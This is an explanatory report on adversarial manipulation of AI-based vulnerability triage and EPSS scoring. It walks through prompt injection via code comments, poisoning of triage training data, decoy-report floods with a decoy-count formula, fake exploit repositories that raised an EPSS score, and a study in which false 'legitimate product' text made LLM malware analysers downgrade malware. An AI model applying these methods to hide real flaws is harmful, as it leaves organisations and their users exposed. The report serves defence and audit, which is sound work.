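# Adversarial manipulation of AI-based vulnerability triage, and human audit of its decisions

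## How do automated systems decide which security findings come first?

Vulnerability triage means deciding which reports of possible security flaws in software are real, how urgent each is, and who should deal with it. Organisations need it because they receive more reports than they can act on. Software now does much of this work, using fixed rules, statistical models and, more recently, large language models that read the code and write a verdict. Some of what these systems read (source code, public descriptions of vulnerabilities, online discussion) comes from outside the organisation, and an attacker who can influence it may be able to get a real vulnerability ranked low or closed. This report covers how such manipulation works and how people can check the decisions afterwards.

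The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which organisations use to triage their own security findings. The database is a public catalogue of CVE records, each of which identifies and describes one known vulnerability. NIST (2026) reported that submissions of new CVEs rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST staff added details such as severity scores to almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, they have prioritised CVEs that meet set criteria and labelled the rest "lowest priority".

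### From detection to a decision

A finding is a report of one possible vulnerability, from a scanner, a code analyser, a model or a person. Suppose a company checks a web application with a static analysis tool, which examines code for flaws without running it. The tool traces data from where users can supply it to where it could do harm, and reports that a user-supplied ID reaches a database query. If that path is real, the application may have an SQL injection flaw, which would let an attacker run their own database commands.

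At this point the finding is only a claim, and a person or an automated system has to triage it. Triage may lead to a ticket for the developer who owns the code, and then a fix. It may also lead to deprioritisation, which means ranking the finding lower so that the team handles it later or never, or to dismissal, which means closing it as false, harmless or not applicable. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) describes a finding much like this one for which dismissal was correct. The code converted the ID to an integer before the query ran, and an integer cannot contain the characters that the attack needs. If the conversion had been on a different path through the program, the same verdict would have been a wrong dismissal, meaning the dismissal of a real vulnerability.

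### Scoring, ordering and filtering

Deciding which findings come first involves three operations that people often treat as one. Scoring attaches a number or label to a finding, ordering determines which finding someone looks at next, and filtering removes findings from the queue. A severity of 9.8 is only a score until someone writes a rule that uses it, such as "highest first" (ordering) or "close everything below 4" (filtering).

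The distinction matters because the same mistake has different consequences. Suppose a system gives a real vulnerability too low a score. If the score only orders the queue, the finding sits at position 900 instead of position 9, and in a long queue it may never be reviewed. But it stays open, so anyone who sorts the list by a different column can still come across it, and new evidence of attacks can raise its score.

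If the score closes the finding, nobody has a reason to look at it again. A wrong dismissal also produces the usual signs of success, because it shortens the queue, lowers the count of false positives (reports of flaws that do not exist), and saves analysts time, just as a correct one does. Unless an attack or an outside report exposes the error, someone has to deliberately review closed findings to discover it.

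When staff are short, ranking findings can have the same effect as filtering them. *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), guidance from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for its security officers, describes a hypothetical officer with 3,000 CVEs and a deadline. About 95% of the CVEs have a predicted chance of exploitation below 1%. The team fixes the other 150 and leaves these 2,850 in the backlog until after the assessment. If the team never returns to them, the cut-off will have filtered them out, even though nobody dismissed them.

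### What CVSS, EPSS and the KEV catalogue measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. An analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what privileges the attack needs, how much it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and similar factors. A formula turns these answers into a base score. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* classes 7.0 to 8.9 as "high" and 9.0 to 10.0 as "critical", and states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". Further metrics can adjust the base score for changing circumstances or for one organisation's systems, but the national database has supplied only base scores. Its analysts have assumed the worst where facts are missing, so a vulnerability about which the vendor disclosed nothing would get a 10.0. Since April 2026, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the body that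 submitted the CVE has already provided one.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a machine-learning model to estimate, with daily updates, the probability that a CVE will be exploited within 30 days. The estimate covers attempts anywhere in the world, so it doesn't show whether a particular company's copy of the software is exposed. GitHub's advisory database displays both the probability and a percentile, which is the share of other vulnerabilities that score lower (GitHub, 2024). The two are easy to confuse, and because the great majority of CVEs have a probability below 1%, a CVE can have a high percentile and a small probability. The current model, version 5, covers more than 318,000 CVEs, and Empirical Security scheduled its release for 15 June 2026 (*EPSS V5 Is Here*). The company, which helps build the model, reports that version 5 achieved 0.633 in its own test, against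 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists vulnerabilities without scoring them. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have actively exploited the flaw, and a clear remedy such as a vendor's update. These conditions limit the catalogue to flaws that have already been exploited, and they keep it short. An undated copy of CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* held 1,371 entries, well under 1% of all CVEs. CISA recommends using the catalogue as one input to prioritisation.

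The choice of ranking rule can reverse the order of a queue. Three of the CVEs that CMS listed after scanning Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable application, show this effect.

| Finding | CVSS | EPSS, September 2023 | Place by CVSS | Place by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-30547 | 9.8 | 0.08% | 1 | 3 |
| CVE-2019-10744 | 9.1 | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| CVE-2020-8203 | 7.4 | 1% | 3 | 2 |

Sorting by EPSS instead of CVSS moves the most severe finding from first place to last. If CISA added CVE-2020-8203 to KEV, a team that fixes KEV entries first would start with the finding that CVSS ranks last. All three EPSS probabilities are low, though, and a team might reasonably use severity to choose between findings at 2% and 1%.

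In *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) tested how many exploited vulnerabilities each rule would have caught. Among 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023, they found 90 that security vendors had publicly reported as exploited.

- CVSS of 7.0 or more caught 81 of the 90. Only 0.5% of the CVEs it selected were among the 90, which implies a to-do list of roughly 16,000.
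- KEV membership caught 78, and 74.3% of its selections were among the 90.
- EPSS of 8.8% or more caught 44, with 4.9% of selections among the 90.

Their own rule combines all of these. A CVE counts as a threat if KEV lists it or if its EPSS reaches 8.8%; threats with a CVSS of 7.0 or more become "critical" or "high", less severe threats go to "monitor", and everything else goes to "defer". The two urgent groups caught 77 of the 90 with a list of about 850. (Unless KEV lists one of them, all three Juice Shop findings would land in "defer", whatever their order.)

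The saving in work looks real, but the rest of the comparison is less convincing. The severity cut-off moved eight exploited CVEs out of the urgent groups, and Shimizu and Hashimoto concede that two of them, both reachable over a network, may not have belonged in "monitor". They also claim 48 exploited CVEs that neither KEV nor EPSS would capture individually. By their own breakdown, KEV caught 41 of these and EPSS caught the other 7, so adding EPSS to KEV gains seven.

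The test probably favoured KEV, since vendors' public reports and the KEV catalogue both record publicised attacks. The EPSS scores came from an older version of the model and were taken on the last day of the period, when much of the exploitation had presumably already happened. An earlier and much larger study by Jacobs and colleagues, quoted in the newer one, found nearly the reverse, with EPSS catching 82.0% of exploited vulnerabilities at the same threshold and KEV only 5.9%. The finding that CVSS produces a long list does hold up, as Empirical Security also finds that a 7.0 cut-off includes more than half of all published CVEs. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* describes CVSS as the default for over a decade, and argues that a queue sorted by it alone spends limited staff time on hypothetical attacks.

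### What a language model adds

EPSS and KEV cover only vulnerabilities that have a CVE record. A flaw in a company's own unpublished code normally has none, so neither covers the SQL injection finding described earlier. The team has the static analysis tool's rule name, its severity label and the path it traced. They need to determine whether data can actually travel that path and cause harm at the end of it.

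Static analysis tools often get this wrong, partly because they are designed to avoid missing flaws and so tend to assume that every route through the code is possible. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a standard set of test programs. The program puts a user's input into a list between two fixed words, deletes the first word, and then reads the second of the two remaining items. That item is always the other fixed word, so the user's input never reaches the database. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, still reports an injection, because input goes into the list and a value from the list goes into a query.

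A language model can work through those list operations much as a human reviewer would. In Agrawal and Ahi's system, SAST-Genius, the analyser Semgrep first flags a possible flaw. The software then collects the flagged code, the path from user input to the dangerous operation, and context such as which functions call which. With this information, it prompts the model to judge whether the input leads to an exploitable flaw of the stated type. The model, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for the task, returns "true positive" or "false positive" with a short explanation.

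The reported savings from SAST-Genius are large. On 25 open-source projects with about 250,000 lines of Python, Java and JavaScript, Semgrep alone produced 350 findings, of which 225 were false positives. SAST-Genius produced 190, of which 20 were false positives. Precision, the share of reported findings that are real, rose from 35.7% to 89.5%, and analysts' average triage time fell by 91%.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. SAST-Genius reported all 170 vulnerabilities in the set of real ones, a result unusual enough to raise the question of whether the tool's own output helped define the set, although Agrawal and Ahi say they built it from expert analysis and public vulnerability reports. They also trained the model partly on publicly known vulnerabilities, so the training and test material may overlap, and part of the training data is proprietary, which makes the result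 hard to reproduce. Only 125 of Semgrep's findings were real, and filtering can't add findings. The other 45 must have come from the model's additional analysis, so the fall from 225 to 20 reflects a change in detection as well as filtering.

ZeroFalse is closer to a pure filter. It takes CodeQL's alerts, adds the code along each path and a short set of rules for the type of weakness, and asks a model for a verdict. Iranmanesh and colleagues tried ten models on two test sets. The OWASP Java Benchmark consists of synthetic programs, on which CodeQL raised 1,974 alerts, 525 of them false. OpenVuln had 58 alerts from seven real Java projects, 35 of them false.

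In this study, a "positive" is a false alarm that the model correctly spots, so recall is the share of false alarms removed and precision is the share of dismissals that were right. F1 combines the two into one number, with a maximum of 1. The best F1 was 0.912 on the synthetic set (Grok 4) and 0.955 on the real projects (GPT-5). On the real projects, GPT-5 removed 32 of the 35 false alarms and dismissed no real vulnerabilities.

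However, F1 does not distinguish between dismissing real findings and failing to remove false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 0.910 on the synthetic programs to 0.372 on the real ones because it removed only 8 of the 35 false alarms. This wasted effort, but the model dismissed no real findings. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.904 on the same alerts, but its precision of 0.868 implies that it wrongly dismissed five of the 23 real findings. A team choosing by F1 would therefore pick gpt-oss-20b, even though it is the more dangerous filter.

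The real-world set is also very small and unbalanced. One project, Keycloak, supplied 19 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real findings. Iranmanesh and colleagues labelled each alert by comparing it with the fix for a known CVE, so an alert about a different, undiscovered flaw would count as a false alarm. The prompt also mattered. GPT-5 scored only 0.621 on the real projects when given a plain code snippet without the traced path and the rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the plain snippet (0.615) than with the fuller prompt. A result for one model and prompt is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

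### Where such triage is in use

Commercial products already use language models to help score vulnerabilities. Tenable, for example, sells vulnerability scanners with a priority score called the Vulnerability Priority Rating. According to Tenable's *VPR enhancements FAQ*, generative AI reads selected web articles at scale and tags CVEs as, for example, exploited in the wild or targeted by ransomware. A second model uses the tags to predict exploitation in the near term. The language model thus influences a finding's place in the queue, but in this role it doesn't read the customer's code or close findings. Vendor documentation can show that a feature ships, but it would take independent surveys of users to show how many teams rely on it, or how many let a model close findings that no person has seen.

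Agrawal and Ahi propose a pipeline for other organisations in which software automatically suppresses every finding that the model labels a false positive and opens a ticket for every finding it labels real. They also recommend that human analysts make the final decision on the most severe vulnerabilities. These recommendations conflict when the model wrongly labels a severe vulnerability a false positive, because the software then suppresses it and it never reaches an analyst.

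## Where can an attacker influence the ranking, and what counts as success?

An attacker who benefits from an unfixed vulnerability has to keep it from reaching the people who would fix it. They may have planted the flaw by contributing code to a project, or found it in someone else's software and want time to exploit it. A supplier that wants to avoid an embarrassing disclosure could have the same aim. Their options depend on which triage inputs they can write to. A contributor controls code and comments. Someone who only found the flaw controls neither, but can post about it online or send the team other reports to deal with.

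| Input | Who can write to it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Code and comments | Employees, contractors, outside contributors | Whether a tool reports the flaw, and whether a model judges it real |
| Change descriptions (text submitted with a code change) | Whoever submits the change | How a model interprets the change |
| Dependencies (outside software that a product includes) | Their maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | The code under examination, and which CVEs appear to apply |
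| Public scores | Scoring bodies directly; the public indirectly, if a score draws on online activity | A CVE's rank at every organisation that uses the score |
| Supplier statements (claims about whether a flaw affects a product) | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier | Dismissal as "not applicable" |
| Other tools' output | The tool's maker, anyone who compromises the tool, and authors of the code it quotes | The evidence behind a model's verdict |
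| Past decisions | Analysts and developers who can close findings, and earlier models | What a new model learns, and which similar findings the software suppresses |
| Incoming reports | Often anyone with an account | The length of the queue, the rank of everything else in it, and staff time |

Several of these routes require no break-in. Projects invite outsiders to write code, comments and reports, and at least one public demonstration has changed an EPSS score through online activity. Tampering with a dependency or a security tool usually requires a break-in. In March 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, and five days later two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects applications to language models. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes malicious code that stole passwords and access keys, with no mention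 of altered scan results. But anyone who can publish a scanner release could also change which flaws the scanner reports.

### Deceiving the model or going around it

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the item being examined so that a model that otherwise works normally misjudges it. For example, *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) reports that language models overlook small but meaningful bugs in code that follows a familiar pattern.

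Data poisoning changes the data a model learns from. If an attacker marks enough real findings of one type as false positives, a model trained on those decisions may dismiss the next finding of that type. The effect appears only after retraining, and it can extend to findings the attacker never touched.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to change what a language model does by placing text in data the model reads. For example, a file under review might contain a hidden instruction to ignore a flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, covers evasion and poisoning under predictive AI and adds prompt injection for generative AI. These categories overlap in triage. A code comment might falsely claim that another function has already checked the input. The comment contains no instruction, but it reaches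 the model by the same route as an injected command and can cause the same wrong dismissal.

An insider who is authorised to suppress findings can misuse that right without deceiving a model. They close the finding, perhaps with a plausible reason, and the system accepts the closure as it should from an authorised person. Better models and cleaner inputs don't prevent this, so an organisation has to limit who can close findings and check what they close.

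Outsiders can get the same power by stealing an account. During the LiteLLM attack, a researcher publicly reported the malicious package on GitHub. The attacker, who controlled a maintainer's account, closed the report 61 minutes later.

### Delay and displacement

A wrong dismissal is the most lasting result an attacker can get, but a delay may be enough. If exploiting the flaw takes two weeks, the attacker only needs to delay the fix that long, and moving the finding from "critical" to "medium" may achieve that. The attacker can also delay the fix without altering the finding, by pushing other findings above it.

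Suppose a team fixes the top 50 findings each week, and the target ranks 46th. The attacker submits five decoys (findings that look more urgent than they are), and all five rank above the target. The target drops to 51st and misses the cut-off. Its score hasn't changed, and auditors who checked that score and the evidence for it would find nothing wrong. In general, pushing a finding at rank *r* out of a queue with capacity *c* takes *c* − *r* + 1 decoys.

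Those five decoys delay the target by only one week. Once the team has cleared the top 50, the target is first in line, and its position then depends on new arrivals. If 45 new genuine findings outrank it every week, five new decoys a week will hold it back indefinitely. If only 20 do, the attacker needs 30 decoys a week, which someone would probably notice. The attack therefore needs the fewest decoys against a team that can barely keep up.

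The arithmetic assumes that a decoy takes as much work as a genuine fix. If the team can reject a decoy in a tenth of that time, five decoys use up only half a slot and the target still gets its fix that week. The attacker would then need 41 decoys to delay the fix. Decoys work best when they are slow to disprove, so a well-written false report does more damage than an obviously false one.

Researchers who study intrusion alerts have modelled similar limits. *SAC-AP* (2022) gives the defender a fixed budget and each type of alert its own investigation cost, and gives the attacker a separate budget for mounting attacks. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) assumes an attacker who knows the system's full state. That is a sensible worst case for designing a defence, but a real attacker often can't see that the target ranks 46th, so they would have to send extra decoys to be safe. *RADAMS*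 (2021) uses the term "informational denial-of-service" for attacks that overload analysts' attention.

### Four ways to measure an attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases that a system judges correctly before an attack and wrongly during it. Evaluators can also compare the miss rate, the share of all real vulnerabilities that the system fails to recognise, with and without the attack.

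The attack success rate and the rise in the miss rate can give quite different impressions. Suppose a system recognises 80 of 100 real vulnerabilities. Under attack it misses 20 of those 80, an attack success rate of 25%. Because language models' answers vary between runs, it might also recognise five of the 20 it missed before. It would then miss 35 in total, and its miss rate would have risen by 15 percentage points, from 20% to 35%. A much worse system might recognise only 10 of the 100 and lose eight of them under attack. Its attack success rate would be 80%, but its miss rate would rise by only eight points, from 90% to 98%. Its main problem is that it misses nearly everything even without an attack.

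Both measures treat a verdict as right or wrong. Shift in tier counts how many levels a finding drops, which captures partial downgrades. The count of real cases lost from the queue covers vulnerabilities that the team would have handled in a given period but didn't because of the attack. In the displacement example, the first three measures are all zero, while the last is one. Calculating this count requires knowing the team's capacity and what else was in the queue, so testing a model on its own isn't enough.

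### Why a downgrade short of dismissal matters

*ALIBI: Adversarial Legitimacy Injection in Binary Input against LLM Malware Analyzers* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, September 2026) tested language models that judge whether a program is malicious, and its results show how much the choice of measure can hide. (The July 2026 paper *ALIBI: Adaptive Agentic Attacks on LLM-Based Vulnerability Detectors via Adversarial Code Comments* is a separate study, of comments in source code.) Malware analysis shares a weakness with vulnerability triage, because in both a model assigns a priority using evidence that the attacker partly wrote.

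The researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs. For each one, software extracted the file's details, the system functions it calls and any readable text, and a model rated the program benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. They then added a small section of text to each program, which never runs, falsely describing the program as a legitimate security product. The additions didn't change the program's behaviour or hide any of the suspicious evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally rated 35 of the 50 malicious, and the comparison between models uses those 35.

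| Model | Rated benign under attack | Rated below malicious under attack | Average drop, out of 3 tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 2.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0.43 |

Choi and colleagues report two attack success rates. The strict rate counts only files whose verdict changes from malicious to benign, and it is 85.7% for Gemini and zero for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The soft rate counts any verdict below malicious, and it is 71.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.7.

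The soft rate matters because analysts usually work through files rated malicious before those rated suspicious. If 60 files carry the top rating and the team can examine 50 this week, a file that drops one tier has to wait, even though no model rated it safe. The study had no analysts or queue, so it didn't measure this delay, but any team that works in tier order and runs out of time will delay such files.

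Which attack looks more dangerous can also depend on which rate is used. Against Gemini, one weaker false story got 40.0% of the files rated benign and 68.6% rated below malicious. Another got 51.4% rated benign and 60.0% below malicious. The second looks more dangerous if an organisation reviews everything rated above benign, and the first does if it only gets to the files rated malicious.

A model's confidence could fall even when its verdict didn't change. Among files that each model still rated malicious, stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes are small and would affect the order of the queue only if it sorts by confidence within a tier.

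The false story worked, but when the researchers gave Gemini explicit commands instead, none of the 35 files changed to a benign rating. A filter that looks for commands would therefore miss the attack that worked. Telling the model to treat text inside files as unverified claims helped only partly. In a separate run on the same files, it cut the number of malware files rated benign from 29 to 15.

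The figure for GPT-5.5 Pro is probably too high because the researchers counted downgrades from Gemini's original verdicts rather than from each model's own. Their confidence comparison includes nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro rated suspicious both before and after the attack. If those nine are among the 35, the attack lowered the rating of at most 16 files instead of 25.

The main result for Gemini also concerns a model that Google has since replaced. Under attack, Gemini rated 16 of 40 malicious Linux programs benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro rated one below malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated three below malicious. Choi and colleagues think the cover story suited the Windows programs better because those programs do many of the same things as security products.

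The researchers made one attempt per file, using text they had fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker, who sees the response and tries again, might do better. However, the researchers had already rewritten the text after some models recognised an earlier version as suspicious, so the results reflect some adaptation.

### Floods of AI-generated reports

An attacker can cause displacement just by submitting reports, and language models have made convincing reports easy to produce. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. The project began paying for security reports through a bug bounty in 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by project lead Daniel Stenberg, explains why it was ending the program. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15% to below 5% during 2025.

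AI slop was only part of the reason the bounty ended, though people often cite it as the whole reason. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by mid-2025 the project had identified about 20% of reports as low-quality AI output, and about 5% were valid. Roughly three quarters were therefore neither. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too, but he also complained of people exaggerating minor problems. Comparable programmes that paid bounties, including Ruby's and Node's, had seen no meaningful rise in reports.

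Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and most of the team had other jobs.

By spring 2026, curl was getting about one report a day, double the 2025 rate, according to *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. About 15–16% of the reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% were ordinary bugs. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Duplicates added to the load, and Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* describes the same flaw being reported several days in a row.

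In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that worthless reports had been "practically gone" since spring, and that every report of the past few months had involved AI to some extent. That same week, he gave a rate of about 10 new reports a day in *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. Most of the load now came from broadly accurate reports.

A flood of reports can come from a sender that isn't hostile, and even from one the project invited. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl signed up for a free scanning service run by Anthropic and, on 5 November, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs the team had accepted were still unfixed.

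Since 26 October, the team has also handled reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders can help. It has gradually raised the bar for low-severity vulnerabilities and now treats more unlikely cases as plain bugs. That may well be the right policy, but raising the bar when the team is busy would help an attacker whose flaw would otherwise have just cleared it. According to Pinggy's company blog, curl also planned to accept no vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August 2026 because of a flood of slop. That reason is hard to reconcile with Stenberg's statements that the slop had mostly stopped by then.

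Nobody has shown that any of these floods was a deliberate attempt to hide a flaw. Ding and colleagues compare the burden to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a system with traffic, but the comparison is about the effect on the team, not the senders' intent. For curl, the evidence suggests the motive was money. According to the policy text quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". To prove concealment, someone would have to identify a genuine report that the flood delayed and connect the senders to a person who gained from the delay.

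The closest documented case is the LiteLLM attack. After the attacker closed the researcher's report, 334 comments appeared under it, by Boost Security's count. Of these, 293 were generic thanks drawn from eight stock phrases. They came from 123 accounts, most of which appeared to belong to real developers whose login details had presumably been stolen. A similar flood of comments had followed the Trivy attack days earlier, and Boost Security concludes that the goal was to bury the warning.

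The attacker deliberately buried the report, but this concealed an attack already under way, and the comments were canned text, not AI-written vulnerability reports. The burying may also have come too late to affect new downloads. LiteLLM says the package index PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after about 40 minutes, which would have been well before the attacker closed the report. Anyone who had already installed those versions still needed the warning.

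## Can public vulnerability scores be manipulated?

An attacker who wants thousands of organisations to ignore a flaw could try to change a score they all use. EPSS is an obvious target because its model draws partly on material that anyone can publish. The best-known demonstration changed an EPSS score only slightly, and it raised the score, whereas an attacker hiding a flaw would need to lower it.

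### How EPSS turns a CVE into a probability

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the industry body that publishes EPSS, doesn't release the model's code or data. FIRST says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that some commercial partners asked it not to share their data. The most detailed public account of the model is *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which covers version 3.

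That version used 1,477 features, each a single fact about a CVE. Many record the vendor or the type of weakness. Others record whether exploit code (a program that attacks the flaw) is public, whether scanning tools can test for the flaw, how many references the CVE lists, and which phrases its description contains.

The model learns which facts matter from records of past attempted attacks. Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise supplied these records, mostly from intrusion detection systems and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers). Between July 2016 and December 2022, they recorded attempts against 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target machine doesn't have the flaw.

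The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts CVEs through a series of tests, such as whether Exploit-DB (a public archive) holds an exploit for the CVE and whether the description mentions code execution, and assigns a number to each resulting group. Training builds one tree, measures its errors, builds another to reduce them, and repeats. Training version 3 took 65 rounds.

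To score a CVE, the software adds up the numbers from all the trees. The standard formula for converting the total, *s*, to a probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*), so a total of 0 gives 50% and −3 gives about 5%. Since each tree combines several tests, the same fact can change one CVE's score a lot and another's hardly at all.

Daily scoring uses less data than training. Every day, software refreshes the facts about each CVE and runs the trained model on them, but it leaves out recent attacks. According to FIRST, including them would reveal information that its partners sell, and the model would learn to treat a CVE with no recorded attacks as safe when the sensors may simply have missed them. A fake exploit could therefore affect the next day's score, while fake attacks on honeypots could have an effect only after someone retrains the model.

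### Do social-media posts still count?

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reports that version 5 is the current model and that FIRST began publishing its scores on schedule in June 2026.

Version 3 of EPSS counted the Twitter posts that mentioned each CVE over the previous 7, 30 and 90 days. Jacobs and colleagues did not check what the posts said or try to remove automated ones. The research company that collected the posts and hosted EPSS later lost its free access to Twitter's data. Cyentia Institute's *The Death of Infosec Twitter* gives 12 July 2023 as the last day of collection. By then, in a count that tried to exclude bots, posts about CVEs had fallen 87%, to 66 a day.

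Version 4 followed in March 2025. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* lists mentions from hundreds of websites and news feeds among the new inputs, and says the team removed "a handful of sources that stopped updating". It doesn't name Twitter, but Twitter fits that description. The announcement of version 5 doesn't list the model's sources. Twitter posts therefore very probably no longer affect scores, but discussion elsewhere on the web probably still does.

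### The Morphisec demonstration

In December 2024, while EPSS version 3 was still in use, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec tried to change a vulnerability's score from outside (Ikar, 2024, *Exploiting Trusted Systems*). He chose CVE-2017-1235, which had no exploit code on GitHub and few mentions on Twitter. He had ChatGPT write posts about it and created a GitHub repository named as an exploit but containing only an empty file. The CVE's score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and its percentile from the 41st to the 51st.

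Those scores must be percentages, so the predicted chance of exploitation rose from 0.1% to 0.14%, or from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 700. EPSS's own files give probabilities from 0 to 1, and on that scale 0.1 would mean a 10% chance. But FIRST's *The EPSS Model* reports that in October 2023 only 2.7% of the CVEs it examined scored 10% or more, so a 10% score would be at around the 97th percentile, not the 41st.

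The CVE jumped ten percentile points because most CVEs have such small probabilities that a slight increase moves one past many others. Its new probability of 0.14% was still far below any cut-off a team would be likely to use. The 8.8% threshold that Jacobs and colleagues tested is about 63 times higher.

A CVE that starts near the cut-off could cross it. In Ikar's example, the odds of exploitation grew by a factor of about 1.4. If the same signal had the same effect on a CVE at 7%, its score would rise to about 9.5%, above the 8.8% cut-off. This is only a rough guide, because the effect of a feature depends on the others.

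Ikar may not have caused the rise. He tested one CVE and reports no comparison with similar CVEs that he left alone. FIRST publishes every score daily, so he could have checked whether other scores changed at the same time. He could also have deleted the repository to see whether the score fell. Ikar acknowledges that something else might have caused the change, but points out that the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. That makes a coincidence less likely, though it doesn't rule out a change in the data feeds that affected many CVEs.

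He also made both changes together, so it's hard to tell what each contributed. The posts probably contributed nothing, since Cyentia had stopped collecting tweets 17 months earlier. The repository is the more plausible cause, because the GitHub feature in version 3 recorded only whether exploit code existed. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, notes that EPSS doesn't verify that such code works.

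The developers had already considered this kind of attack in 2023, when Jacobs and colleagues wrote that malicious actors might poison the model's inputs, such as GitHub and Twitter. They left the question for future work because they had no evidence of such attacks and expected the variety of sources to limit an attacker's influence. Neither the version 4 nor the version 5 announcement mentions manipulation or Morphisec.

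Version 5 may still have made the trick harder. Empirical Security says it improved the software that detects and categorises published exploit code, which might now reject an empty file. But the company doesn't report testing the software on deliberate fakes, and a more convincing fake might still pass.

### Why a score is harder to lower than to raise

An attacker can switch on the GitHub feature in version 3 with one fake repository. Switching it off to lower a score is harder, because the attacker would have to remove every repository that the software recognises as an exploit for that CVE. Even then, copies in Exploit-DB or Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, would count separately.

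| Sign that exploitation is likely | To create it | To suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code | Publish something that resembles an exploit | Remove every copy from every source |
| Online discussion | Publish more of it | Stop other people from discussing the flaw |
| Support in scanning tools | Get one tool to add a test | Get every tool to remove its test |
| Alarming terms in the description | Get the CVE record changed | Get the CVE record changed |

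The last row is the exception, because whoever writes the record can make a flaw sound milder as easily as worse. In version 3, the most influential single feature was the number of references in the CVE record, followed by the phrases "remote attackers" and "code execution". Outsiders usually can't edit CVE records, but many software vendors write the records for their own products. A vendor that wanted to play down a flaw could describe it vaguely and cite few sources.

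Vendors' entries may also matter more now. Since version 4, EPSS has used severity and product details from a record's author when the US National Vulnerability Database doesn't provide them. NIST's decision in April 2026 to focus on priority CVEs should make such gaps more common. It is unknown how much a vague record would lower a score, and a vague record might not be an attempt at manipulation.

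A supplier that got the CVE record for a genuine vulnerability rejected would go further and remove its score entirely, since Empirical Security says EPSS no longer scores rejected CVEs. Rejection is common and often routine, for example when two records describe the same flaw. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, 1,457 of the 39,917 CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 were rejected within 30 days.

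An attacker might also find something to add that lowers a score, since a feature can push the score in either direction. FIRST speculates that a KEV listing could sometimes make later attacks less likely, because defenders rush to fix the flaw. But without access to the model, the attacker would have to guess, wait for the next daily score and try again. It would be simpler to raise the scores of other CVEs that the target organisation has to fix, so that they take priority over the one the attacker wants to exploit.

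The easiest option for an attacker is to leave the score unchanged. Someone who finds a new way to exploit an old flaw can keep the code private and use it sparingly, which gives EPSS few new signals. Jacobs and colleagues also say attackers might deliberately choose low-scoring vulnerabilities if defenders start ignoring them, but knew of no evidence that this had happened.

### Poisoning the training data

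An attacker could instead try to change what the model learns by publishing fake exploits for thousands of CVEs that nobody attacks. After retraining, the model would give less weight to the presence of exploit code, so the scores of CVEs with real exploits might fall even though the attacker had only added data.

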